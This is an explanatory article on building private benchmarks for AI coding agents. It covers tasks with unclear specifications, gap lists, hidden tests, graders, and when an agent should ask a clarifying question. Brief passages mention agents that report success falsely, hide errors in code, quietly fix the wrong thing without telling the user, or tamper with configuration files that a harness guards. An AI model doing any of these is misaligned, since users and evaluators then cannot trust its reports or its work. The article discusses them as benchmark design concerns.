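# Private benchmarks for AI coding assistants: testing unclear specifications and clarifying questions

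## What are a private benchmark and an unclear specification?

A benchmark for AI coding assistants is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for grading the results. Universities and AI companies publish many benchmarks, and developers use the scores to compare models. Some engineers also make their own, taking tasks from their daily work and grading the results by their own standards. A benchmark is private if its owner does not publish it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini also took tasks from his daily work, but he made his collection public.

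Tasks from daily work often begin with an unclear request. A specification is a statement of what software should do, whether in a formal document or two lines of chat. It is unclear if it is ambiguous, underspecified or contradictory. A gap is any fact or decision that affects the result but that the specification does not settle. A developer who finds a gap can look for the answer in the existing code, guess, or ask the requester a clarifying question, which is one whose answer would close the gap. A coding model has the same options, so an unclear task can reveal something about its judgement that a fully specified task would not.

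### What a coding agent does with a request

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes a coding agent when software around it, called the harness, lets it read files, run commands and edit code with limited supervision. The harness supplies the model's instructions, tools, context and working loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "agent" for the loop itself and "harness" for the scaffold that manages it, but this distinction isn't needed for most benchmark results.

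*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), from OpenAI, describes the cycle step by step. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools, and a note on the working directory and the agent's permissions. The model then responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, which returns control to the user. The main product is usually the edited code on disk. The closing message may be a report of what the agent did or a follow-up question.

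In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user asks the agent to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, all without being told which files to open. An agent can fill some gaps in a request this way, by reading the project instead of asking the user. But it can also do a lot of work based on a wrong assumption because, as Bolin notes, a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

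The harness also affects how a model can ask questions. Claude Code, for example, includes a tool for asking the user questions. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and it can vary greatly with the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on one set of 300 tasks ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one.

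### Tasks, graders and hidden tests

A coding benchmark has four parts: the task, the starting code, the grading rule and the score. The task is a written request with criteria for success, and the starting code is a snapshot of a project in a known state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, the full record of its messages and tool calls a transcript, and the final state of the project an outcome. Evaluators run several trials per task because a model's output varies from one run to the next. The transcript and outcome can differ, since an agent may report that everything works when it does not. The transcript is also useful for unclear tasks because it records the agent's questions, and a good question may leave no trace in the finished code.

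The three kinds of grader are automated tests, LLM judges and human experts. Automated tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid solution that takes an unexpected form. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. It can assess things that are hard to check with a simple test, such as whether a question was relevant, but its verdicts vary between runs and someone has to check them against human judgement. Human experts' grades are the standard for that check, but they take much more time and money to collect.

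The usual format for tasks in existing projects comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. It then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

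Each task starts with the project as it was before the original developer's fix. The agent receives the issue text and the old code, and must write a change that does the same job as that fix. Hidden tests, which are automated checks the agent never sees, are then run on the finished code. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and must now pass, which shows whether the agent solved the problem. Others passed before the fix and must still pass, which shows whether the agent broke anything else. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes later benchmarks based on this design, including versions for other programming languages, issues that include images, and longer tasks.

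The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which the finished code passes every required check. A partial repair counts as a failure, just like a fix that breaks something else or an attempt that yields no usable code, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. In October 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from the same set, had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

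A resolve rate gives little idea of why an agent failed. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* makes this criticism of pass rates in general, because a drop in the score could mean that the model was overconfident about an ambiguous prompt or that it did not run the tests. Hidden tests can also contain requirements that the request omits. In one task that OpenAI examined, the issue reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read. The agent also had nobody to ask, so nearly any agent would fail, however well it programmed.

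OpenAI excluded underspecified tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It had three software developers review each of 1,699 tasks and removed the 38.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious lack of information in the issue description. This was sensible for a measure of programming skill, but it also removed many of the cases in which a developer would have had to ask the person who filed the issue for clarification.

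### Private benchmarks, published benchmarks and casual trials

The practical reason to keep tasks private is to avoid contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the problems and answers before an exam, since even students who don't memorise them will do better than students who never saw them. SWE-bench is exposed because its tasks come from open-source projects, which many model developers use as training material. An engineer who draws tasks from a closed codebase largely avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or repeat the runs.

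A private benchmark is also more systematic than a casual trial. Many engineers try a new model on whatever task they have that day and form an impression. The next model gets a different task and perhaps different instructions, so the impressions are hard to compare. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has long asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a test he calls "deeply unscientific". He had wondered whether AI companies were training their models for it, and had spot-checked other animals on other vehicles. Dylan Castillo investigated the same suspicion more systematically by having seven models draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times. He found no evidence of special training in the 1,008 drawings. A coding benchmark needs the same discipline. Its owner should write the grading rule beforehand and give every model the same request and the same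 code.

Anthropic says teams get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition. Problems start when users report that an agent feels worse after an update and the team has no fixed set of tasks for checking whether it is.

### Ambiguous, underspecified and contradictory requests

The IEEE, an engineering standards body, recommends that software requirements be unambiguous, complete and consistent. For *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) took clear programming exercises and had GPT-4 write an ambiguous, an incomplete and an inconsistent version of each, which human reviewers then checked.

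A request is ambiguous if it can be read in two or more ways that lead to different software. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one programmer might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while another might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 5.

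An underspecified request lacks information the developer needs to build what the requester wants. "Sort the results" is underspecified when nothing in the request or the project indicates which field to sort by, or in which direction.

A contradictory request contains requirements that no program can satisfy together. Larbi and colleagues rewrote one exercise to ask for a function that should "get the n smallest items from a dataset, but return one item only". For any n above one, the developer has to violate one of the two requirements.

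Yang and colleagues define when a request for code is ambiguous. Let F_I(x) be the output that a program should give for input x under interpretation I. A request is ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, and at least one input x for which F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x). Loose wording is harmless if every plausible reading gives the same output for every input. A benchmark author can apply this definition by finding an input for which two readings give different outputs and writing a hidden test for it. The definition covers only outputs, but in a large project two readings may also differ in speed, security or how easily the next developer can change the code.

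Researchers define these categories differently. Yang and colleagues treat omitted detail as a type of ambiguity called "vagueness". *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) likewise uses "ambiguity" to cover missing goals, missing technical conditions and vague terms used in place of precise ones. A published result on "ambiguous" tasks may therefore be based largely on tasks that are underspecified as defined here.

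### Known and unknown unknowns

In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (July 2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, compares the prompt and other context he gives the model to a map, and the real codebase and its constraints to the territory. He calls the difference between them "unknowns". When the model reaches an unknown, it has to act on its best guess of what he wants, and this happens more often in longer jobs. Even for modest tasks, the description can be far smaller than the codebase. In SWE-bench, the average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines.

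Shihipar sorts what he knows and doesn't know about a task into four classes. Known knowns are what he puts in the prompt. Known unknowns are questions he knows he has not settled. Unknown knowns are things too obvious to him to write down, but which he would recognise if he saw them. Unknown unknowns are things he has not considered. He recommends asking the model to look for unknown unknowns before work starts, for instance when he has to change an unfamiliar part of the codebase.

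All four classes describe the requester's knowledge, which may be quite different from the model's. A known unknown is a gap that a particular person or model is aware of, and an unknown unknown is one they are unaware of, so neither term means much unless it is clear whose unknown it is.

Human analysts have the same difficulty when they gather software requirements. *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) describes knowledge that a customer has but the analyst never receives. The customer may withhold it for advantage, fail to see its value, be unable to put it into words, or not realise they have it. *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues, 2018) reports on a project to detect early signs of dementia from the way people use a computer. The analysts started with known unknowns, meaning that they knew which experts to ask and roughly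 what to ask about, but not the details. The experts only partly agreed with one another, so some of what the analysts had hoped to collect was not settled knowledge for anyone.

A benchmark's author usually has information that the model lacks. Suppose an engineer turns an old change into a task with the request "add a button that downloads the customer's orders". She knows from doing the original work that the file must exclude cancelled orders, but she deliberately leaves this out of the request. The missing requirement starts as an unknown unknown for the model. If the model finds a "cancelled" status in the code and identifies the question of how to handle such orders, the gap becomes a known unknown. Only then can the model deliberately choose between guessing and asking.

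To grade this, the author needs a gap list, written before any run, that records the gaps in the task and their answers. Some benchmarks add a simulated user, a language model that holds the hidden requirements and answers the tested model's questions. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any result, and that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. A benchmark of unclear specifications deliberately breaks the second rule, but it can still follow the first as long as the missing answers are written down and the agent can find them in the code or by asking.

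The engineer who writes the benchmark also overlooks some gaps. If she never considered partially refunded orders, they won't be on her gap list, and a model that asks about them has found one of her unknown unknowns. A grader that gives credit only for questions on the list would treat that question as unnecessary.

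## How do engineers turn their own work into a benchmark?

An engineer who makes a benchmark from her own work can easily save her old requests, but grading the results is harder. When she did the original work, she could look at the result and see whether it was what she wanted. A benchmark needs a rule that replaces that judgement, or at least takes little of her time. Several engineers have described how they write such rules, and their choices affect how much of a real request's vagueness stays in the task.

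### Tests from a chat history

In *My benchmark for large language models*, Carlini (2024) describes nearly 100 tests taken from his own conversations with language models. He thought existing benchmarks looked too much like student homework, whereas he usually wanted a model to start a new project from a description, change existing code (for example, to make it faster or translate it into another language), or answer a question that he couldn't put into good search terms. Some requests depended so heavily on their context that no program could check the answer, so he replaced them with new questions that kept the core of the old ones.

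Carlini calls the collection "a benchmark for me". As long as the answer is right, he doesn't care whether a model reasoned it out or memorized it from someone else's identical question, so contamination worries him less than it would someone measuring general ability.

In Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, a 2024 podcast interview, he gives another reason to write one. A company can collect training data that resembles a popular benchmark and train its model to do well on it, but nobody is likely to do that for an obscure one. He published his tests anyway, hoping that other people would write their own instead of using his. He reckoned that if even 0.1% of people did, there would be hundreds of new benchmarks, and anyone could look up those written by people who do similar work. People usually try about five toy questions on a new model instead, which he thinks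 gives them far too little information when a computer could run a hundred.

### One test, step by step

Carlini wrote a small language for his tests in which `>>` means "and then do", and each step receives the output of the one before it. Willison explains in *yet-another-applied-llm-benchmark* that the language is ordinary Python, which lets programmers define what `>>` does to their own objects through the methods `__rshift__` and `__rrshift__`. The second method allows a chain to begin with plain text.

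One of the tests came from a hobby project. Carlini was planning an entry for a contest in obscure C programming and needed a very small program that writes image files, so he wanted to see how people normally do it. His post prints the test as a chain of six steps:

1. `"Draw an american flag to stdout as a .bmp"` is the request. "Stdout" is the channel to which a program prints its output, and .bmp is a simple image format.
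2. `LLMRun()` sends the request to the model under test and returns its reply.
3. `ExtractCode(keep_main=True)` takes the first block of code from the reply and drops the rest, such as a greeting or an explanation.
4. `CRun(out_bytes=True)` compiles that code as a C program and runs it in a container, a sealed-off environment that protects Carlini's computer from buggy code. The output should be an image file.
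5. `LLMVisionRun("What flag is shown in this image?")` gives the image and the question to a language model that can interpret pictures.
6. Two `SubstringEvaluator` checks look for "United States" and "USA" in the answer. The tested model passes if either one appears.

The last two steps are a crude substitute for Carlini looking at the picture, since a flag with too few stripes would probably pass. He accepts this because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, and he couldn't automate the test at all without a language model as judge. He told Latent Space that he had inspected the judge's decisions and found them almost always correct. According to his project's README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms in May 2024, he also got nearly identical results when he replaced the default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is reassuring for questions as simple as naming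 a flag, but it is weak evidence about harder ones, such as whether a clarifying question was worth asking.

The request in step 1 does not mention C, but step 4 treats the returned code as C, so a model that wrote a good Python program would fail the test. The version in the README does ask for a C program. Someone who already knows the answer can easily leave out a detail like this, and the resulting failure looks like a lack of programming skill.

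Some of the tests have several rounds. In one, the model has to create a repository in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, and record a first change in it. The harness prompts the model for a command, runs it and returns the output, repeating this until a check confirms that the job is done or the model has used four commands. In another, Carlini connects the model directly to a database. Most of the models he tried in early 2024 could do nothing useful with it, but GPT-4 identified the database's structure, looked up the information it needed and made the requested change.

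These tests are early, small versions of the loop that coding agents now run, and the database test rewards a model for investigating before it acts. But the model interacts with a terminal or a database, so it can find out the state of the machine but not what Carlini meant. He told Latent Space that he has far fewer multi-round tests than his real use would justify, because they are harder to grade.

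### Requests left as typed

Carlini's prompts are mostly the questions he originally typed, with no attempt to improve them. "I just want to type my question and get the right answer," he writes. When he complained to people who build models that a model had not been useful, they usually told him he was using it wrong. He replied that this was how he used it, and that if he had to spend a long time phrasing a question, he could often do the work faster himself. He concedes that the model may sometimes have been right to give him the wrong answer, because he had asked the wrong question.

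This approach keeps real vagueness in the benchmark. One of Carlini's requests asks how to change a line of code that loads a language model so that it loads the version "with lm head" (the part of the network that predicts the next word). The expected answer is the class `AutoModelForCausalLM`, although the name of another class, `AutoModelWithLMHead`, is closer to what he typed. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, this doesn't make the test broken, because a test may expect one particular answer to an ambiguous question. Carlini counts a test as broken only if its answer is objectively wrong, for example, that 6 is a prime number.

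On ambiguous questions, the score measures how often a model correctly guesses what Carlini meant. This is useful to him because a correct guess saves him time, but it is less useful for judging how a model handles ambiguity. A model that picks the right class without considering the other gets the same score as one that considered both. A model that asks which class he wants gets no reply.

According to the README, a failure means little. The question might have been badly worded, or the model might have written correct code but given the function a name that the test did not call. Passing is better evidence, since a model is unlikely to write a working Rust program by luck. This asymmetry is tolerable for most programming tests. But on an unclear task, the failures are often what the author most wants to understand, because a model that missed a gap in the specification needs a different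 fix from one that identified the gap and guessed wrong. To tell them apart, the author has to read the transcript alongside a list of the gaps.

Carlini's rules for new tests also forbid contributors from rewording a test because they dislike a model's answer. He argues that models vary so much from run to run that enough trial and error can produce nearly any behaviour, and he wants to see how a model answers a question as a person would normally ask it. Tests must also run quickly, avoid large downloads and have answers that a program can check. He admits that this last rule is very limiting, because much of what he uses models for, especially specific changes to large blocks of code, is hard to check that way.

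In May 2024, GPT-4o passed 49% of Carlini's tests, Claude 3 Opus 43% and GPT-3.5 27%. All three models are long out of date, and even then he warned against using the scores to decide which model was more capable.

### Turning a failure into a test

A benchmark doesn't help in choosing between models if they all pass every task or all fail every task. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (April 2025), the programmer Edward Yang, writing as ezyang, explains that he works with a model as usual and adds a task only when a leading model has failed it. Each task is therefore one that he expected a model to manage but that a good one failed. If later models pass everything, he is happy, because they have become better at his work. The rule does bias the benchmark against whichever model he was using when he collected the tasks.

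A failure also makes the test easier to write. Once ezyang has found a way to tell that some code is wrong, he can turn it into an automated check, and he already has one piece of code that the check should reject. He then looks for a model or prompt wording that passes, partly to get working code and partly to confirm that the check accepts correct solutions. Carlini forbids authors to adjust a test after seeing a model's answer, but ezyang builds his tests from such answers. The two practices are compatible as long as ezyang uses the experiments only to fix grading errors and restores the original wording afterwards.

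In ezyang's main example, a missing detail became the point of the task. He had a recording of a terminal session and wanted each frame as plain text. A program called agg turns such recordings into animated GIFs, so he gave a model agg's source code and asked for a version that produced text. The hard part was deciding when to output a frame. Agg groups some screen updates together, and the model's program grouped them slightly differently. When he explained the grouping in the prompt, the model got it right. He then left the explanation out of the benchmark because he didn't think he should have to give it.

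ezyang's request was underspecified, but the answer was in the code he supplied. A careful programmer could have found it without asking him, which makes the task a fair test of whether a model investigates. ezyang mentions that he could make the task harder still by removing agg's source code from the prompt. But leaving out details makes a task a better test of judgement only if the model has some way to recover them. Without the source code, a model that gets one prompt and gives one reply would have to remember how agg works or guess, so a poor result would show only that it didn't know something it had no way of finding out.

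An author can also set the difficulty when designing the tasks. The developer who blogs as 3h4x (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5* that he compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus in April 2026 on deliberately easy tasks. For the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, he wrote a suite that models could fail. He had promised code with failing tests to repair, text-matching patterns that had to handle awkward inputs, and reasoning problems with traps in them. Carlini would probably object to some traps, because he asks contributors not to write "gotcha" tests, whose only purpose is to show a model failing. He wants each pass to demonstrate something interesting. A trap can meet that standard if avoiding it takes a skill the engineer needs in her work, such as checking a plausible assumption before building on it.

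### Tasks inside an existing project

Most of ezyang's work with models is changing existing projects, which a single prompt and reply imitate poorly. He suggests two other formats. One is a codebase task, for which he records the exact version of the project when he asked for a feature. To test a new model, he restores that version and lets the agent work on it from start to finish. SWE-bench has a similar design but uses popular open-source projects instead of one engineer's own. He also has to recreate the code's original environment, including library versions, or the tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent.

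A transcript task needs less setup. The engineer saves a conversation up to the point where a model did something interesting and has another model continue from there. For example, if a model keeps adding code that hides errors instead of reporting them, ezyang would collect transcripts that stop just before it does this and check whether a new model or a new instruction leads to the same habit. He could check with a simple scan of the new code, without running the project. To test clarifying questions, an engineer could cut a transcript just before a model made a bad assumption and see whether other models stop to ask.

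ezyang doubts that transcript tasks are good for comparing models, however. The saved conversation contains the choices of the model that produced it, and another model might never have arrived at that point. He expects the method to work best for testing changes to the instructions given to one model. It also requires a harness that shows the full prompt, which ruled out most of the popular closed-source AI editors in 2025.

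The developer Ali Khallad has built a private suite of codebase tasks, which he describes in *I Tested Claude Fable 5 Against Private Benchmarks It Has Never Seen* without releasing the code. He starts with real bugs from projects he has worked on and rebuilds each one as a small, self-contained, broken application. The agent gets a clean copy and a bug report like one a software tester would write, which gives symptoms and constraints but no file names or hint of the cause. After the agent finishes, the harness copies in hidden tests and runs them in a container with no network access. The tests operate a real browser and check what appears on the screen, so they accept any repair that fixes the bug without breaking anything else. The harness also takes a fingerprint of the configuration files beforehand and cancels the run if the agent has changed them.

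In June 2026, Khallad gave Fable 5 one attempt at each of four tasks in Claude Code. He had already tried the tasks on other agents, so he could compare the results.

| Task | Khallad's rating | Claude Fable 5 | Earlier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a dashboard reset briefly when the user changes page | Medium | Passed in 286 seconds | Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 179 seconds |
| A log reports successful deliveries that the receiver contradicts | Medium | Passed in 192 seconds | GPT-5.5 passed in 206 seconds |
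| Some events disappear when several arrive in a short burst | Hard | Passed in 227 seconds | GPT-5.5 failed after 847 seconds |
| Two visual glitches appear when the user drags a card between columns | Extreme | Failed after 966 seconds | Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed after 400 seconds |

With only one attempt per task, the pass counts are anecdotal, and the details of the repairs are more informative. Khallad had written a reference solution for each bug, and all three of Fable 5's successful repairs changed a different part of the program than his did. If he had graded by similarity to his own solutions, he would have rejected all three.

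For the burst task, Khallad had marked two mechanisms near the bug as decoys, meaning plausible places to make a change that were not part of his intended solution. Fable 5 combined both into a repair. Khallad traced the code line by line, expecting to find a flaw, and found none. A rule against touching decoys would have wrongly penalised this repair, even though he knew the code well and had written the task himself.

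On the dashboard task, Fable 5 handled a problem that Khallad had not known about and that was missing from his answer key. His own repair kept the old data on the screen while the new page loaded, so a user who switched from one record to another could briefly see data belonging to the wrong record. Fable 5 added a check to prevent this. The hidden tests could not detect the difference, so the check did not raise the model's score, and Khallad found it only by reading the code. Agents will sometimes find such gaps, and an author who reads at least some of the solutions can add them to the gap list for the next version.

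A bug report that gives only symptoms still makes it fairly clear what the user wants, and the cause of the fault is somewhere in the code. Khallad's suite therefore mostly tests how well an assistant investigates. A feature request is more likely to leave unclear what the user wants, and the code may not contain the answer.

### Saving the task before the work begins

An engineer who builds a task from finished work already knows how it turned out, so when she writes down the request, she may accidentally add a detail she learned only halfway through. Carlini avoids this by reusing the words he typed at the time. Some researchers who evaluate AI agents have been trying a more deliberate method, in which the engineer collects the task while doing the work.

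Before starting a task, the engineer saves a copy of the repository and writes a rough statement of what she intends to do. She then works as usual and saves her solution. Afterwards, a language model expands the rough statement into a specification that an agent could reasonably carry out, and drafts criteria for an LLM judge. The engineer checks the criteria because good ones are hard to produce automatically. An agent then gets the old repository and the expanded specification, and either the judge or the engineer grades its work.

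Engineers turn their own work into benchmarks to include tasks that are usually left out because they are hard to grade. The goal may be unclear, or success may be hard to check even when the goal is clear. Long software projects probably contain many tasks of both kinds. Models tend to do best on tasks where they can measure their own progress, for example by running a test suite. Those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so a benchmark made up of them is likely to overstate how well an agent would do on ordinary work.

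Human grading can correct for this, but it is slow. The aim is to keep each grading below about 5% of the time the task itself took, or 24 minutes for an eight-hour task. Twenty gradings would then take about as long as doing the task once, which is reasonable because the engineer can reuse the task on many models and harnesses. She can grade quickly because she has just done the work and remembers the decisions in it, so she can ask herself whether she would have accepted the agent's version in place of her own. If she had to study an unfamiliar problem first, 24 minutes would rarely be enough. Obvious failures take very little time to grade, and most of the effort goes into borderline cases.

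But her advantage will fade. A year later, she may have to relearn the task before she can grade a new model's attempt, and the project may have changed. She can slow this by writing down the reasons for her decisions while she still remembers them, which is also the best time to write a gap list.

Expanding the rough statement makes the task much less useful for testing clarification, because an agent with the full specification has little reason to ask anything. The engineer could instead give the agent the rough statement and keep the fuller specification as the answer key. The differences between the two documents are then a first draft of the gap list. In the earlier example of the download button, the first entry would be the exclusion of cancelled orders. The list will also include gaps that the engineer discovered only while working.

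She would still have to edit the list, because a language model given the finished code may write accidental choices into the specification as requirements, such as the order of the columns in the downloaded file. If the grading then requires that order, good work will fail, as it could with the scikit-learn test described earlier. For each entry, she has to decide whether she would have rejected a different choice.

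### Requests that are vague on purpose

Some engineers deliberately make vagueness part of the test. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its own benchmark, CursorBench, after its team noticed that public scores no longer matched what developers thought of new models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes two CursorBench tasks. One consists of a stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when a program crashed) and the single word "fix". The agent has to work out what the user wants, find the cause and check its own repair. In the other, the user wrongly says that the fault is in a particular module, to test whether the agent challenges the claim or accepts it and looks in the wrong place.

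In the second task, the user gives a wrong detail and believes it, rather than leaving a detail out. An agent can discover the error by investigating, but it then has to decide whether to tell the user or quietly repair the right module. Both would pass a hidden test of the finished code, so a grader would need the transcript or the closing message to see whether the user learned that the original diagnosis was wrong. Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, reports that the model scored 72.9% on CursorBench at its highest effort setting, a record at the time. That score covers the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show how the model did on either of these tasks.

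Jason Agostoni's public benchmark, Ship-Bench, starts with a much larger open-ended task. *An AI Benchmark That Tests Real Coding Workflows* describes how he gives agents a short brief for a knowledge base, an application in which people browse, search, edit and organise articles. He chose it because it is bigger than a to-do list but familiar enough that results would not vary wildly between runs. The brief lists five possible features but requires only the first three in the first version, so the agent has to decide what to build now and what to postpone. The application must be simple to run on one computer but able to support about 100 people at once. The brief leaves open the details of the screens, the data and the search method.

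The agent then works through five roles. As architect, it chooses the technology and the structure of the data. As designer, it decides the layout and how each screen behaves, and as planner, it divides the work into stages. As developer, it writes the code, and as reviewer, it tests the finished application against the brief and the earlier documents. Each role produces a document or program that the next one uses, and each receives a score out of 100. A human and an LLM both grade the work, because Agostoni thinks checking against a rubric is not enough for the more subjective roles.

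In Ship-Bench, the architect and the designer have to write down their decisions, so a grader can see what the agent assumed before any code exists. In an ordinary coding task, an agent may settle a dozen open questions without mentioning any of them. Agostoni also expects a weak decision in an early role to cause visible trouble in a later one, as it would in a real team. The brief asks for current libraries where practical, and he wanted to see whether agents would look up the latest versions online or rely on memory.

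Carlini has one answer in mind for an ambiguous question and fails any other, while Agostoni accepts any decision that the agent can defend. Agostoni's grading is fairer to the agent, but it works partly because a knowledge base is a familiar product, so conventional choices are nearly always acceptable and a model's training data contains plenty of them. The rule that a download must leave out cancelled orders, however, comes from one company's practice. An agent could give excellent reasons for including them and still build something the company can't use.

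The roles also reward an agent for settling questions by itself. The architect should leave as few decisions open as possible, and the developer should add no new ones. Agostoni describes no credit for asking whoever wrote the brief what he wants, although a human architect given five features and a vague target for the number of users would probably have started by asking.

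## When should a coding model guess, investigate or ask?

Agostoni left decisions open on purpose, but requirements often go missing because the person writing the request never thought to state them. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, the blogger jonathanpgabor describes asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal clone of Git. The program passed some simple tests that Codex had written and that were hidden from the model. When he looked more closely, he found four problems. Two broke explicit instructions about what certain commands should do, and one seemed to him a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the program could commit and modify files outside the repository, the folder it was supposed to manage.

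This is a serious fault, because opening a stranger's project with the program could overwrite files elsewhere on the user's computer. But the instructions did not cover this risk. jonathanpgabor then tried a stronger model, GPT-5.2-codex, with an updated set of tests. It did better on average but still allowed the escape from the repository in 75% of runs. He ran it only "a couple times", so the percentage is rough, but the first model's omission was clearly not a fluke.

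### Testing what the instructions omit

jonathanpgabor also audits benchmarks, and if he were auditing this task he would mark a test for the escape as too strict. It penalises the agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it. The usual repair is to add the rule to the instructions. But an author who does this for every constraint, side effect and edge case ends up with a task that measures only whether the agent can follow instructions and write the code. He suspects that this partly explains why coding agents have improved more on benchmarks than in real work. His advice is to leave out some requirements, especially those that would be obvious to a human developer, and see which ones agents miss.

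People can disagree about what counts as obvious. One reader replied that a reasonable developer might leave this check out of a first version, especially if they didn't know what the clone was for. The reader expected models to do much better if the request said the code was for a billion-dollar company's product.

A more basic objection is that no model can know what is only in someone's head. That is true of the exact warning text in the scikit-learn task. But many gaps are not like this:

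- Professional judgement can close some of them. A developer who knows how version-control tools go wrong will block paths that lead outside the repository without having to ask.
- The answer to others is in the code. ezyang's model could have found out how agg groups screen updates by reading agg's source.
- Some depend on a decision that only the requester can supply. If nothing in a company's code or records shows whether its downloads should include cancelled orders, the agent has to ask.

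An unstated requirement is therefore fair to test if the agent can discover it. An author can check this by noting beside each entry on the gap list where the answer is. The note also shows whether a good agent should investigate or ask. If the answer is plain from the code, the agent should find it there rather than waste the requester's time with a question. It should ask about a decision that nobody wrote down, since searching the code for it would waste time.

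### Building context before writing code

Professional judgement depends on knowing what the software is for, because the same request can call for different work. In the January 2026 essay *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, ezyang imagines asking an agent to "implement a CLI calculator", meaning one that runs in a terminal. He would be baffled if the agent also built an automated test suite, a crash reporter and a system for collecting usage data. But if he planned to release the calculator to users, leaving out the tests would be negligent, though a crash reporter might still be overkill for something so simple. Collecting usage data would be wildly inappropriate in an open-source program that runs only on the user's own machine, but could make sense in a company's internal tool.

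ezyang argues that a senior engineer can tell what a project needs, even when nobody asks for it, because she builds context before she codes. An experienced engineer hired to lead a large project would not sit down and start typing. She would review code, read documents, question people, shadow colleagues who deal with failures and do a few small starter tasks. Telling a model to act like a senior engineer does not give it any of this knowledge.

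He considers three ways a model might get this context. The user could write it into the prompt, but would have to start again for each new project. The user could instead tell the model how to gather the context itself, although the model might have to talk to people to get all of it. Or, if researchers find a way for models to keep learning on the job, a model could build up context slowly, as a new employee does. He is not sure users would welcome the result. Most people expect a coding agent to ask a few questions at the start, and would be surprised if it asked about partner teams and the organisation's priorities for the next six months.

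The essay makes its argument without measurements, but it points to an easy mistake in private benchmarks. An engineer knows why she wanted a change and who was going to use it, but if she gives the agent only the code and one line of instructions, it has less context than a colleague would have had. She can explain the purpose without giving away the requirement. In the Git task, for example, she could say that people will use the program to open projects from strangers, but not mention paths outside the repository.

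Context and access to the requester don't help, however, if the model doesn't notice that something is missing. A model that assumes every file will be inside the repository won't ask whether some will be outside it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that models struggled to tell complete requests from underspecified ones. The models could evidently use answers when they got them, since interacting with the user improved their performance by up to 74% over working alone.

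### Comparing the cost of a guess and a question

Once a model has noticed a gap, it can weigh the cost of a wrong guess against the cost of asking. Suppose it sees several readings of a request and believes that the likeliest is correct with probability p. If it guesses, it builds that reading and is wrong with probability 1 − p. Let L be the cost of a wrong build, including the time the requester spends discovering the mistake and explaining it. The expected loss from guessing is then (1 − p) × L. If the model asks, it pays the cost of the question, c, and builds the right thing. It should therefore ask when

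(1 − p) × L > c

This is a simple case of a problem from decision theory, the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which goes on to measure when in a long task an answer helps most, traces the theory to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general form for language-model agents. Before asking a question q, the agent considers each possible answer y and estimates V(y), the value of the best action it could take after hearing that answer. It then weights these values by the probability of each answer and subtracts V, the value of the best action it could take now:

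value of q = Σ P(y) × V(y) − V

The agent picks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it, and acts if no question is worth asking. The simpler rule follows if a correct build counts as 0, a wrong one counts as −L, and the answer removes all doubt. If p is the probability that the agent would build the right thing without asking, the expected value of acting now is −(1 − p) × L. The value after an answer is 0, so the question is worth (1 − p) × L.

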